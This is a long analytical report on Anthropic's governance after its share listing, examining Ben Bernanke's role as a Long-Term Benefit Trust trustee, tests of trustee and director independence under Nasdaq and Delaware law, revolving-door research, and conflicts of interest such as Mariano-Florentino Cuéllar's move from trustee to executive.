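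The threat may also be weaker than it sounds. Organising a vote of this size among the shareholders of a listed company would probably take weeks at least, so trustees who acted quickly could delay a release before anyone stopped them. The founders may also be able to block such a vote with their special share. Bernanke does not need the job, and losing it for being too careful would hardly damage his reputation. He might still give in to protect the Trust, reasoning that this dispute is not worth its survival and that he should save its powers for a worse emergency. But a trustee could reason that way in every dispute, and then the Trust would never use its powers.

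Fried and Reiter found another limit in the certificate of incorporation in force this spring. Decisions on matters listed in a private agreement with investors could require approval from 61% of the serving directors or from one particular director, apparently one elected by investors. The Trust's majority of four directors out of seven is only 57%, so it might not have been enough for those decisions. The public does not know which matters the agreement covered, or whether the rule survived the share sale.

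Few companies seem keen to copy these arrangements. Gioino points out that neither Sutskever nor Murati set up guardians at their new companies. Fried told Gioino that others might try Anthropic's structure if it works for 10 or 15 years. If Anthropic's competitors have no guardians, its trustees could achieve less than they hope by holding a model back, because another developer may release something similar. Fried and Reiter make the same point about guarded firms in general.

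### What happens when former officials join companies

Researchers have studied the revolving door across thousands of companies, so the evidence isn't limited to famous failures. Supporters say that former regulators help companies follow the rules, and critics fear that regulators go easy on their future employers. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) argues that both sides wrongly treat the revolving door as a single practice. Results do vary with whether a study measures share prices, risk or government contracts.

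In *Do Politically Connected Boards Affect Firm Value?* (2009), Goldman, Rocholl and So used hand-collected data on the political connections of board members at large American companies in the S&P 500. They found that when a company announced the nomination of a politically connected board member, its share price rose by more than general market movements would explain. They also found that after the Republicans won the 2000 presidential election, companies with Republican connections gained value and those with Democratic connections lost it.

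The election result suggests that investors valued access to whoever was in power. Bernanke has little such access to offer. A Republican president appointed him to lead the Fed and a Democrat reappointed him, but he has been out of government since 2014. A share price also reflects only what investors expect a director to be worth to them, which may have nothing to do with better oversight. No one can repeat the test for Bernanke, because Anthropic's shares did not trade publicly when he joined.

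Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, examined financial firms that hired people from the Federal Reserve and five other American regulatory bodies between 2001 and 2015. Of the 994 listed firms in their sample, 31% had at least one former regulator on the board or in senior management. On the day a firm announced such a hire, its share price rose by an average of 0.6% more than those of the rest of the industry.

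In the quarter after the hire, the part of a firm's share price movements that general market swings don't explain fell by about 7.5% of its average. For example, if this part was typically 2% a day, it would fall to about 1.85%. The firms also borrowed less relative to their size, partly because they paid smaller dividends. Firms with former regulators were more likely to have a chief risk officer and a risk committee. The effects were mostly stronger for people from the Fed and other agencies that monitor banks' risk-taking.

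This is much less encouraging for Bernanke's appointment than it looks, because risk did not fall when a firm hired someone from an agency that did not regulate it. The Fed does not regulate Anthropic, so his appointment resembles the cases in which Shive and Forster found no effect.

Shive and Forster also studied financial firms whose chief executives gained regulatory experience when they were elected to the board of a regional Federal Reserve bank. These firms had not sought a former regulator, and their risk did not fall. Shive and Forster conclude that firms hire former regulators when they already see a need to reduce risk, perhaps because a regulator has told them to. A hire is then a sign that a company wants to be more careful, but may not itself reduce the company's risk. They found little evidence that regulators were more lenient with firms that hired former regulators in the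 two years before and after the hire, though they could count only enforcement that became public.

How recently someone left government also seems to matter. Emery and Faccio (2025), in *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, traced the careers of 420,153 people in top positions at 12,869 firms between 2000 and 2018. More than half of the firms had at least one person who had worked at one of 187 American government agencies. When someone joined a firm within two years of leaving an agency, the firm's chance of winning a contract from that agency in a given later year was 74% to 87% higher than it had been three or more years before the move. For example, a 4% chance would rise to about 7%.

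Firms also became more than twice as likely to renegotiate their contracts, and when they did, the price increases were 24% larger. Emery and Faccio found no rise in contracts when the former official had been out of government for more than two years. They call their main findings descriptive, so the figures don't prove that the former officials caused the change.

Bernanke had been away from the Fed for twelve years when he became a trustee. On this evidence, any advantage from fresh contacts and inside knowledge had probably disappeared long before. His appointment is therefore less likely to win Anthropic special treatment, and he is less likely to be able to tell the company much about how today's officials think. A count of contracts can't measure the parts of his experience that would last longer, such as judgement in a crisis.

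The most direct evidence on central bankers comes from a study of banks. In *Banking on Politics*, Braun and Raddatz compared the names of 10,829 cabinet ministers, central bank governors and financial regulators with those of 62,981 bank directors in 146 countries, and found only 218 matches. Banks with a former official on the board were larger, more profitable and less risky than other banks, and they borrowed less.

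However, countries with more of these connections had more corruption, less developed financial systems, and banking rules that tended to favour bankers. These are correlations, and poorer countries have more such connections. The pattern remained when Braun and Raddatz accounted for national income, but weak institutions could still explain both the appointments and the rules.

The same director might therefore make a company more cautious while weakening the rules that govern its industry. Governments are still deciding how to regulate AI, and legislators may listen to a former Fed chair more readily than to a company's lobbyists. There is no public sign that Bernanke has argued for lighter rules on Anthropic's behalf. If he did, he might affect the company's risks more that way than he could as one of five trustees.

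## How is independence defined and tested?

Roger Ferguson owns Alphabet shares and Ben Bernanke owns no Anthropic shares, yet both count as independent. Anthropic calls its trustees independent mainly because they have no financial stake in the company. The Nasdaq stock exchange, where both companies are listed, considers a director's jobs, payments and relatives, but owning shares does not in itself disqualify a director. Judges in Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, also consider friendship and gratitude. Only Anthropic's test applies directly to Bernanke, but it omits factors that the other tests consider.

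### No shares, no profits, pay for time

When Anthropic announced Bernanke's appointment, it said its trustees are independent of management and investors because they have no equity or share of profits and are paid only for their time and service.

The rule removes a trustee's financial reason to avoid decisions that could lower the share price. A trustee who owned 10,000 shares at the November offering price of $83 would hold $830,000 in stock, and would lose $41,500 if a delay he pressed for cut the price by 5%.

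A fee can also affect judgement, because a trustee who needs the money has a reason to avoid upsetting the people who could stop paying it. That reason is stronger when the fee is large relative to the trustee's other income. Anthropic doesn't state the amount in its announcements or on the cover of the prospectus, where it describes the trustees as "financially disinterested". Bernanke probably doesn't need the money, but a rule also has to work for future trustees who might.

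It also matters who would pay if somebody sued a trustee. Companies usually promise to cover their directors' legal costs, an arrangement called an indemnity. A trustee without an indemnity might avoid any decision that could anger investors, but if Anthropic provided it, he could have to rely on the company to pay his lawyers during a dispute with its managers.

The published conditions do not mention work for other companies or investments in them, so as Anthropic words the rule, a trustee could own shares in a competitor or a chip supplier and still qualify. The share sale also makes the rule unclear for pension savings, because funds that track the whole American stock market will probably buy Anthropic shares. A strict reading of "no equity" would bar trustees from investing in such funds, though few people would consider a tiny indirect holding a serious conflict.

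The trust agreement is the natural place for detailed terms on fees, indemnities and outside work. It became public on 26 October as one of the 33 prospectus exhibits listed by Rijo. The exhibits also include contracts on indemnification and directors' pay, but contracts for directors do not automatically cover trustees.

### What Nasdaq asks about directors

Under Nasdaq's test, the company's board must decide whether a director has any relationship that would interfere with independent judgement. Some relationships rule a director out whatever the board thinks.

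| Relationship that rules a director out | Limit | Period |
|---|---|---|
| The company employs the director | Any employment | Now or in the past three years |
| A relative is an executive officer of the company | Any such post | Now or in the past three years |
| The company pays the director or a relative | More than $120,000 in any twelve months, not counting fees for board service | Past three years |
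| The director or a relative is a partner, executive officer or controlling shareholder of an organisation that does business with the company | Payments above 5% of the recipient's revenue for the year, or $200,000 if that is more | This financial year or the past three |
| The director or a relative is an executive officer of a business whose pay committee includes one of the company's executives | Any such link | Now or in the past three years |
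| The director or a relative works for the company's outside auditor | Current partners, and anyone who worked on the company's audit | Past three years for audit work |

"Relative" covers spouses, parents, children, siblings and in-laws, and anyone else who shares the director's home, apart from domestic staff. A relative's ordinary job at the company does not disqualify a director. A director whose daughter was an engineer at Anthropic could still count as independent, but not if she were its finance chief.

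The limit on business ties is generous when the company receiving the money is large. If a director runs a business that buys access to Claude, Anthropic is the recipient, so the limit depends on Anthropic's revenue. *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports revenue of $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. Based on those six months alone, the limit rose from $58 million to about $815 million. A customer that exceeded the limit in 2025 could be well under it a year later without spending less. The board could still decide that the relationship was too close.

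Under Nasdaq's rules, owning shares does not by itself prevent a director from being independent, because the rules are mainly meant to stop managers from influencing the directors who supervise them. A director with many shares and no other tie to management may be willing to dismiss a poor chief executive. Anthropic is instead concerned about pressure from shareholders to put profit before safety. Ferguson's shares are therefore acceptable at Alphabet but would disqualify him as a trustee at Anthropic.

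Audit committee members face a stricter federal rule. They cannot accept any consulting or advisory fee from the company, however small, and they cannot be affiliates, such as people who control the company. Newly listed companies can phase in compliance. Anthropic's registration took effect on 18 November, so a majority of its audit committee must be independent by mid-February 2027 and every member by November 2027.

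None of these rules applies to a trustee who is not a director, but they could matter if a trustee later joined the board. Suppose Anthropic paid a trustee $150,000 a year. Because that fee would not be for board service, he would probably have to wait three years before the board could call him independent under Nasdaq's rules. Those rules would not stop him from becoming an employee instead, and Anthropic's published conditions include no waiting period. Cuéllar moved from the Trust to an executive post in August.

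### An exemption that comes from the Trust

Nasdaq normally requires a majority of a listed company's directors to be independent, and independent directors must also decide executives' pay and oversee the choice of board candidates. A company is "controlled" if one person, group or organisation holds more than half of the voting power for electing directors. Controlled companies are exempt from these three requirements, but not from the rules on audit committees. The reasoning is that a shareholder with that much power can protect its own interests.

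Anthropic calls itself a controlled company on the cover of its prospectus. It qualifies because the Trust can elect most of the board, not because of the founders' special share. The Trust is supposed to provide independent oversight, but its power over the board also lets Anthropic skip some of the usual independence rules.

Anthropic uses the exemption for at least one committee member. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article carried by KSL, reports that the company put Daniela Amodei on its board's nominating and governance committee. She is Anthropic's president, chairs its board, and is the chief executive's sister, so she could not count as independent under Nasdaq's rules.

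The practical effect may be small, because the trustees choose four directors without needing the committee's approval and the founders control the vote for the other three. But such committees usually also write the board's governance rules and advise on which directors count as independent, and an executive now has a say in that advice.

Anthropic could probably have met the requirement for a majority of independent directors anyway. Of the six directors in early October, only the Amodeis were executives. Reed Hastings is the lead independent director, according to KSL. If the other three non-executives also qualified, four of the six directors were independent.

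### Friendship and gratitude in Delaware courts

Delaware judges usually consider independence when a shareholder sues on a company's behalf, often claiming that its own directors harmed it. Directors normally decide whether their company should sue, so the court has to ask whether they could decide fairly about suing a particular colleague. A director may be independent for one decision but not for another.

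In *In re Oracle Corp. Derivative Litigation* (2003), shareholders accused Larry Ellison, the software company's chief executive, and three other directors of selling shares because they knew bad results were coming. Oracle asked two new directors, both Stanford professors, to investigate, and they recommended dropping the case. Neither depended on the accused for money, and both had secure jobs.

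The judge, Leo Strine, refused to accept that the two Stanford professors who had investigated were independent. One of the accused was a fellow Stanford professor who had taught one of them. Another was a Stanford graduate whose family foundation had given the university millions. A third, Ellison, had donated to the university and was considering much larger gifts. Strine wrote that "homo sapiens is not merely homo economicus", meaning that people care about more than money. He doubted that the professors could ignore these ties when deciding whether to accuse a colleague and important donors of a serious wrong. He didn't find that they had acted in bad faith, and the accused directors later won the case on its merits.

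Ordinary friendship is often not enough to disprove a director's independence, especially when the shareholder has the burden of proof. In *Beam v. Stewart* (2004), the Delaware Supreme Court accepted that directors could be independent of Martha Stewart, who held 94% of the votes in her company, even if they were her friends and went to the same weddings. The court reached a different result in *Sandys v. Pincus* (2016), where the tie was stronger. A director of the games company Zynga and her husband co-owned an aeroplane with the company's founder.

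In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court treated gratitude as a reason to doubt a director's independence. A shareholder had sued the chief executive and directors of Blue Bell Creameries, which one family had led for generations, after three people died from eating its contaminated ice cream. One director had joined the company as an administrative assistant in 1981 and risen to finance chief. The family had also helped raise $450,000 for a local college, which named a building after him. A lower court considered him independent, partly because he had once voted against the chief executive. The Supreme Court disagreed, because deciding to sue a member of the family that had made his career was much harder than voting against one.

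Blue Bell's directors also had no committee for food safety and no regular way to hear about it. The court held that directors must make a good-faith effort to monitor the risks most important to the business. At Anthropic, those risks would surely include dangerous models. Its board has a safety and risk committee. In late October, the committee's members were Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, both elected by the Trust.

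The Delaware approach can identify ties that a rule about money misses. Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs the Trust, is a former managing director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, as Lichtenberg mentions. Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei and has worked at Anthropic, co-founded GiveWell. This tie alone is much weaker than those in the Oracle or Blue Bell cases. People who have worked for the same charity may hardly know each other, so a judge would want to know how close Shah and Karnofsky are. Bernanke has no publicly known tie of this kind to Anthropic's founders.

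### How SB 21 changed the presumption

Delaware changed its corporate law in March 2025 through Senate Bill 21 (SB 21). Tesla had already moved its legal home to Texas, and other companies were threatening to leave because they considered Delaware's judges too ready to side with shareholders. In *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group* (2026), the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the law against a constitutional challenge.

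Courts already presumed that directors were independent, but a shareholder could overcome the presumption with facts that created a reasonable doubt. SB 21 made this harder at listed companies. If the board has decided that a director meets the exchange's test, a court must apply a heightened presumption that the director is disinterested in a transaction to which he is not a party. Only "substantial and particularized facts" about a material interest or relationship can overcome it. The heightened presumption clearly covers disputes about transactions, but its effect on lawsuits about poor oversight, such as the one against Blue Bell, is less settled.

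Supporters argue that companies need to know before they sign a deal whether a court will accept their directors as independent. Nasdaq's test gives them a fairly clear answer, while nobody can be sure how a judge will interpret a shared university or a charity dinner. Critics reply that the test mostly covers money, jobs and relatives, so the ties that mattered most in Delaware's courts now have less weight. The two Stanford professors, for example, would probably have passed Nasdaq's test.

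The law also gives more weight to the board's own view of whether its members are independent. In the Zynga case, the board had not classified two directors as independent under Nasdaq's rules, and the court counted this against them. Being classified as independent now protects a director much more strongly than before. At Anthropic, two founders sit on the board that decides this classification, and one of them is on the committee likely to advise on it.

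SB 21 probably helps the directors whom the Trust elects, since a director does not lose the presumption of independence merely because someone with an interest in a transaction nominated him. The presumption does not cover trustees, who have duties under Delaware trust law. A judge could use the reasoning about friendship and gratitude to decide whether a trustee had been loyal to the Trust's purpose.

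### Comparing a trustee, a director and an adviser

Rishi Sunak, Britain's finance minister from 2020 to 2022 and later its prime minister, became a paid, part-time adviser to Anthropic in October 2025. He said he would give the pay to a charity he had founded with his wife. The committee that reviewed former ministers' jobs at the time told him not to lobby the government on the company's behalf for two years after leaving office. This condition did not address Anthropic's influence on him.

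The table applies the tests to Bernanke, to a Trust-elected director such as Hastings, and to Sunak. Where a Nasdaq rule does not apply to someone, the table gives the probable result if it did.

| Test | Bernanke (trustee) | Director elected by the Trust | Sunak (paid adviser) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: no equity or share of profits | Applies; he meets it, according to Anthropic | Does not apply | Does not apply; no public record of whether he holds shares |
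| Anthropic: pay only for time and service | Applies; Anthropic's announcements give no amount | Does not apply; directors may receive shares | Does not apply; he is paid, but the amount is not public |
| Nasdaq: no employment in the past three years | Does not apply; would probably pass | Applies; none is known to have worked for Anthropic | Does not apply; would probably pass if he is not an employee |
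| Nasdaq: no more than $120,000 a year besides board fees | Does not apply; would depend on his fee | Applies; other payments not known | Does not apply; would fail if his fee is higher, probably even if he gives it away |
| Nasdaq: no close family or business ties | Does not apply; none publicly known | Applies; depends partly on trade with the director's own company | Does not apply; would need a full check |
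| Delaware: no friendship or debt of gratitude that would bend judgement | Designed for directors; no such tie publicly known | Applies to each decision separately | Rarely relevant, because he makes no decisions for the company |
| SB 21: heightened presumption | Does not apply | Applies if the board finds that the director meets Nasdaq's test | Does not apply |

The director has the most direct power and faces the most tests, which is sensible. But Bernanke and his colleagues can remove that director and are subject to far fewer outside rules. They have to meet Anthropic's conditions and their duties under trust law, while no stock exchange checks their family ties or past payments. The main gaps in the table for the director are facts that securities law generally requires a listed company to publish, such as directors' pay and large transactions with directors' businesses.

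### Independent of shareholders, but of management?

A trustee who owns no shares can still depend on Anthropic's managers. The lawyers who designed the Trust acknowledged this fairly openly in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, where they described a balance between "a degree of independence" and "a close working relationship" with the company.

That relationship gives managers several ways to influence the trustees. Managers supply most of the information that the trustees see. The trustees can request resources, but they might have to ask the company they are questioning to pay for their own lawyer or technical expert. They must also consult the directors and the chief executive before choosing a new trustee. Managers cannot veto the choice, but the trustees may prefer a candidate whom nobody at the company opposes.

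A contract may also have limited the Trust's choice of directors. Shortly before the share sale, loops inferred from the certificate of incorporation that the Trust was party to a private voting agreement, which could have required it to appoint directors in certain ways. Such agreements usually end when a company lists its shares, so this one may no longer matter. If a similar promise survived, it could restrict even a trustee with no financial interest.

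Anthropic has also planned for its board to become more independent of shareholders. According to KSL, directors will serve staggered three-year terms once the founders' special share is gone, so shareholders will be able to replace only about a third of the board each year. This will protect cautious directors from impatient investors, but it could also protect directors who are too close to management.

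The Federal Reserve has had this problem even though it does not let its bank examiners own shares in banks. In 2009, while Bernanke was Fed chair, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much before the crisis. Beim found that they deferred too much to the banks. Some examiners worked inside the banks and relied on bank staff for information, and one person he interviewed had seen "the capture set in" within three weeks.

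Trustees have less contact with Anthropic than those examiners had with the banks, so they are less likely to adopt the managers' point of view by working beside them. But they may depend more on what managers choose to show them, since examiners could go through a bank's records themselves. So a useful test of independence would also measure how often the trustees hear from people management did not select, such as worried employees or outside reviewers.

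## Which conflicts of interest remain when a trustee owns no shares?

Anthropic designed the Trust so that its trustees would have no financial interest in the company. A trustee may still have another employer, hope for a job at Anthropic or owe a duty to a government. Two trustees have left because of other work that overlapped with the Trust's, and a third left to become an Anthropic executive.

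A conflict of interest is an interest or duty that could influence how a person carries out another duty. Having one is not misconduct, and people with useful experience often have several. An organisation can ask the person to disclose the conflict or to stay out of the decisions it affects (recusal). It can also require the person to sell a holding or give up an outside job (divestment), or impose a waiting period between one post and the next. Each remedy has drawbacks, and the right one depends on the kind of conflict.

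### Bernanke's work for Citadel and PIMCO

In April 2015, about fifteen months after Bernanke left the Fed, the hedge fund Citadel announced that he would be a senior adviser (Fortune, 2015). According to City Index's *Former Fed chairman Ben Bernanke signs on as advisor to Citadel*, which cites the New York Times, he was to give Citadel's investment committees his analysis of the world economy and meet the fund's investors. He received an annual fee but no bonus or stake in the firm.

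Two weeks later, Bernanke also became a senior adviser to PIMCO, one of the world's largest bond managers. He said he would limit his Wall Street advising to those two firms and remain full time at the Brookings Institution, according to Daily Sabah's *Pimco hires Bernanke as senior adviser* (2015).

His work for PIMCO had probably ended well before he joined the Trust. In March 2025, PIMCO (2025) announced that he was retiring as chair of its Global Advisory Board after ten years. PIMCO's *Global Advisory Board* page listed five people in July 2026, and he was not among them.

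No public record shows whether he still advised Citadel that month. In August 2026, the biography *Ben S. Bernanke* from Brookings, his main employer, mentioned the Trust but neither Citadel nor PIMCO. The omission is weak evidence that the Citadel role had ended, because short biographies often leave out advisory work. Keeping the role would not have been improper, since Anthropic's published conditions for trustees do not rule out such jobs.

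An adviser's conflicts of interest depend more on his work than on his job title. PIMCO's advisers attend forums where its investment staff discuss the economy, and when Bernanke retired, the firm thanked him for his guidance to its Investment Committee. Such an adviser talks directly to the people who decide what to buy and sell. If he also receives confidential briefings from an AI developer, he has to keep that information from influencing what he tells them.

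People entering government have to disclose much more than Anthropic's trustees do. According to a letter about Kevin Warsh's nomination to lead the Fed, published by the Senate Banking Committee, federal law requires nominees to reveal the assets inside their trusts and investment funds, so that they cannot hide a troublesome holding inside a larger one. That law does not apply to Anthropic's trustees because they hold no public office.

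His employer, Brookings, may know more about his outside interests than the public does. Brookings' *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2025) requires employees and resident affiliates to get written approval before they take a material interest in a company that supplies Brookings, funds their own work there or could otherwise create a conflict. But the policy exists to protect Brookings, and an outside job that does Brookings no harm can still be awkward for the Trust.

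### A trustee who learns a launch date early

A hypothetical trustee advises a hedge fund for a fixed annual fee. On Monday, Anthropic tells the trustees that it will release a much more capable model in ten days. On Wednesday, the trustee is due to speak to the fund's investment committee about the economy. The fund would make about $5 million if it bought a million Anthropic shares at $83 and the launch raised the price by 6%.

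US insider-trading law prohibits people from trading on important non-public information when doing so breaches a duty of confidence. The trustee would almost certainly owe such a duty, so he could not buy the shares himself or tip off a fund that pays him a fixed fee in return for a personal benefit. In *Dirks v. SEC* (1983), the Supreme Court interpreted "benefit" broadly enough to include a better reputation that leads to future earnings. The fixed fee might therefore not protect him, since a profitable tip could make the fund more likely to renew his contract.

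Insider trading law may also cover trades in other companies' shares. In 2024, a California jury found Matthew Panuwat, an executive at the drug company Medivation, liable for insider trading. He had learned that another company was about to buy Medivation and then bought options on the shares of a similar firm. How far this reasoning extends is less settled, but it matters for AI because a powerful new model could raise the share price of a chip supplier and lower that of a software company. A trustee could have faced this conflict even before November 2026, when Anthropic's own shares were not yet publicly traded.

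Insider-trading law is much less effective against a hint. Suppose the trustee never mentions the launch on Wednesday but sounds more optimistic about technology companies than he did a month earlier. The committee knows he oversees Anthropic and may draw its own conclusion. A prosecutor would struggle to prove that the trustee passed anything on, and the trustee might not realise that he had.

Investment firms try to prevent such leaks with information barriers, which separate people who hold confidential information from those who trade. Securities and Exchange Commission rules give a firm a defence if the person who made the trade did not know the information and the firm had reasonable procedures to prevent its misuse. The hedge fund could therefore keep the trustee away from anyone who trades technology shares.

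But the fund pays him to advise those people. A barrier strict enough to work would remove most of his value as an adviser, and a weaker one would depend on his ability to keep what he heard as a trustee from influencing his advice. The fund could instead stop trading in Anthropic, its competitors and its suppliers. This is safer, but few large funds would want to give up trading in some of the world's most valuable companies for one adviser.

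If a trustee recuses himself by cancelling a scheduled talk to an investment fund's committee, the committee might infer that something is about to happen. He could avoid this by agreeing beforehand never to discuss AI companies with the fund, but an economist can hardly talk about growth or investment in 2026 without mentioning AI.

He could also recuse himself at the Trust, but he would have to do so before Monday's briefing, because he would still know what he heard there even if he sat out a later vote. A trustee who missed every briefing with information that could move a share price would miss much of the work the Trust chose him to do.

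When a trustee actively advises a fund that trades in AI companies, the best remedy is therefore divestment, which here means giving up one of the two posts. Mark Carney, a former governor of the Bank of England, set a precedent when he became a candidate for political office in Canada in January 2025 and resigned from the PIMCO board that Bernanke chaired. For advisory work that has ended, disclosure is enough, as long as the trustee no longer receives money from the firm.

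### Could Anthropic give money to a trustee's employer?

Trustees also have ordinary jobs, and organisations like Shah's health charity and Fontaine's policy institute usually rely on donations.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced a Public Benefit Fund, to which it would contribute 5% of its shares. According to Kahn, the fund will donate to philanthropic organisations and may also support people whom AI has harmed, such as workers who have lost their jobs. Anthropic began trading at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, which makes 5% worth about $75 billion. The fund would then be one of the largest charitable funds in the world.

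The fund is separate from the Trust, and there is no public report that it has given money to Shah's or Fontaine's organisation. But the possibility of a grant is enough to create a conflict. A charity's chief executive is responsible for raising money, so a trustee in that job who hoped for a large grant would have a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic's managers. He would gain nothing personally, so the rule against owning shares would not prevent this conflict.

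Recusal would not help, because trustees do not award the grants. The fund could refuse to support any organisation that employs a trustee. That rule would be clear, but it could deprive patients of money because their charity's chief executive is also a trustee. A milder rule would have people with no connection to Anthropic's management decide on such grants and require the fund to publish each one.

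Somebody also has to decide which ties are too remote to matter. Michèle Flournoy, for example, advises PIMCO and sits on the board of the institute that Fontaine runs. A complete list of his connections as a trustee would include this indirect link to PIMCO, but it would be unreasonable to ask him to resign over it. If trustees had to publish every such tie, readers would struggle to find the few that deserve attention.

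### Cuéllar's move to Anthropic

On 9 July 2026, Anthropic listed Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar among the trustees Bernanke was joining. By 4 August, Cuéllar had agreed to become the company's first chief global affairs officer.

Cuéllar had been a trustee for just over six months. According to Social Science Space's *Cuéllar Leaving Newly Begun Post at CASBS for Global Policy Role* (2026), he began running a research centre at Stanford University only in July and gave up that post and a similar one at the university on 10 August. At Anthropic he reports to Daniela Amodei, and his work includes managing relations with the US government, according to Reuters' *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy* (2026).

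Anthropic announced that he had stepped down from the Trust to join the company, and that the trustees would choose a successor in the normal way. It did not mention his pay, a waiting period, or when talks about the job began. If there was a waiting period, it lasted a few weeks at most. Outsiders could not check the rules at the time because the Trust did not have to make public filings about them, as loops pointed out in October.

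Critics can argue that Cuéllar's move from the Trust to a senior job at Anthropic weakens the Trust even if he behaved impeccably. A trustee has to be willing to oppose Anthropic's managers, and one who hopes to work for them has a reason not to. The other trustees have now seen that their post can lead to such a job. Executives can also own Anthropic shares, so the ban on equity may only delay a trustee's financial interest until he joins the company.

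One-year terms make the temptation stronger, because a trustee who expects his colleagues not to re-elect him may start to think about his next employer while he still has a vote on who sits on the board.

There are good replies to the concern that a trustee might go easy on a company in the hope of a later job there. Cuéllar had just begun two prestigious jobs at Stanford, so he hardly needed work. There is no public evidence that he went easy on the company while he was a trustee. Managers who want an honest colleague may prefer someone who has disagreed with them. A ban on later employment could also put off good candidates, especially younger ones, who would be giving up a possible career at one of the most important companies in their field for a part-time post they might hold for only a year.

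These replies defend Cuéllar convincingly, but they do less to address the incentive for future trustees. The worry applies much less to Bernanke, who turns 73 this month and has not held a full-time executive job since he left the Fed.

US government rules offer a possible remedy. Officials must stay out of matters that affect a company's finances once they start negotiating a job with it. Those who file public financial reports must also notify an ethics office of the negotiations within three business days. The Trust could easily copy both rules. Trustees would then recuse themselves when the temptation is strongest, and the other trustees would know why.

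A waiting period would reduce the conflict of interest that exists before a trustee starts negotiating for a job at the company. If Anthropic could not hire former trustees for a year, Cuéllar could not have started before the summer of 2027, and few trustees would shape their decisions around a job so far off. The drawback is that Anthropic would have gone without an experienced diplomat during a difficult year with the White House, though it could have hired someone who had never been a trustee.

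Former trustees may also join a competitor. Paul Christiano left the Trust in April 2024 and became a director of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. After nearly two and a half years, most of what he knew about Anthropic's unreleased models would have been out of date. If he had moved directly, he could have taken current secrets with him, and even a strict confidentiality agreement would have been hard to enforce. A waiting period of a year or two suits this risk well because secrets about AI models become outdated quickly.

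### Matheny, Christiano and public duties

Two of the Trust's first five trustees left over conflicts between that role and another public-interest job. Jason Matheny, who ran the research organisation RAND, left in December 2023 to avoid possible conflicts with RAND's policy work. Christiano left four months later to become head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tested AI models.

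Neither of them stood to make money from the overlap. RAND advises government departments on questions such as how to regulate AI, and its recommendations could help or harm Anthropic. If Matheny had stayed, readers of a RAND report that favoured Anthropic might have wondered whether his other post had influenced it, and RAND's advice could have lost some credibility even if he had done nothing wrong.

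Christiano's conflict was more direct. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let the institute test their new models before release. If he had been a trustee while working there, he would have owed loyalty to a purpose that mirrors Anthropic's own, and OpenAI, its main competitor, would have had good reason to object.

Recusal works when two jobs overlap only occasionally. For example, a trustee who teaches at a university can stay out of decisions about contracts between Anthropic and that university. Resignation was the only practical option for Christiano, because recusal would have meant avoiding one of the few companies his institute tested, leaving a large gap in his work.

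The Trust does not seem to treat every policy job this way. According to Anthropic, when Cuéllar became a trustee in January 2026, he was president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a policy research institution, and chaired the board of the Hewlett Foundation. He had also helped lead a working group that advised California on advanced AI models. He stayed at Carnegie for about half a year after becoming a trustee. Fontaine still runs a policy institute that publishes research on AI and national security.

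Matheny may have taken a stricter view because RAND works closely with government departments, or because he personally worries more about appearances. Either way, outsiders cannot easily tell which other jobs the Trust lets its trustees keep.

A very strict rule on outside ties would also leave the Trust with few experts to choose from, because most people who know a great deal about AI safety work for a developer, a government or an organisation that tries to influence one of them.

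The conflict created by Bernanke's position at Brookings is easier to manage. Brookings publishes research on economic policy, and he may well write about AI and employment there. Disclosure suits this conflict because readers can judge his argument for themselves once they know he is a trustee of a company with an interest in it. His Brookings biography mentions the Trust, but few people check an author's biography before reading an article, so he should mention it in the article too.

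### Access to former colleagues at the Fed

Most legal limits on what a former Fed chair may do last two years, on the assumption that an official's contacts lose value with time. For Bernanke, those limits ended in early 2016.

| What a former Fed chair may not do | How long the limit lasts | Did it still apply to Bernanke in July 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Contact the Fed, or top officials elsewhere in government, to seek official action for someone else | Two years | No |
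| Represent others in a specific case that was under his responsibility in his last year | Two years | No |
| Work for a bank that is a member of the Federal Reserve System | Two years, unless he served his full term as a governor | No |
| Represent others in a specific case in which he took a substantial personal part | For life | Yes |
| Reveal confidential information about banks that the Fed supervised | No time limit | Yes |

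The lifetime ban covers specific matters, such as a bank's application or a lawsuit. Anthropic was founded in 2021, seven years after Bernanke left the Fed, so he cannot have worked on a case about the company while he was there. He is now free to call the Fed on Anthropic's behalf, though there is no public sign that he has done so.

When Ben Bernanke joined Citadel in 2015, he held himself to a somewhat stricter standard than the law did. "I ruled out any firm that was regulated by the Federal Reserve," he said, according to City Index. He had turned down offers from banks to avoid even the appearance of a conflict. The law already barred him from working for member banks until the following year, but his rule had no end date and also covered other firms the Fed regulated.

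Bernanke's rule did not cover firms that profit from understanding the Fed but are not supervised by it. Bond prices fall when interest rates rise, so a bond manager gains a great deal if it can predict the Fed's next decision. Daily Sabah reported that some competitors of the bond manager PIMCO had criticised the Fed under Bernanke for being too close to the firm, and thought this closeness might have helped PIMCO interpret monetary policy.

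Anthropic would also pass Bernanke's 2015 test, because the Fed does not regulate it. But in April 2026, the Fed's chair helped summon the largest American banks over one of Anthropic's models. A test based only on who regulates whom leaves out companies that greatly concern a regulator but are outside its authority.

Two years is arguably too short for personal relationships to fade. Warsh was a Fed governor from 2006 to 2011 and worked closely with Bernanke during the financial crisis. A call from a former chair would probably still get through quickly. In government contracting, the advantage of hiring a former official disappeared after about two years. This suggests that such access loses much of its commercial value, though the finding may not apply to a friendship formed in a crisis.

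Britain faced the same problem when Rishi Sunak became an adviser to Anthropic fifteen months after he left office as prime minister, about as long as Bernanke had waited before joining Citadel. The committee that reviewed his appointment told him not to lobby the British government for Anthropic, use privileged information from his time in office, or advise the company on bids for government contracts.

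The ban on lobbying ended in July 2026, a few days before Bernanke became a trustee. The committee could only advise, and it could not punish a former minister who ignored it, whereas an American official who breaks the rules on contacting former colleagues can go to prison. The American rules are much stronger while they apply, but after two years both men could contact most of their former colleagues freely.

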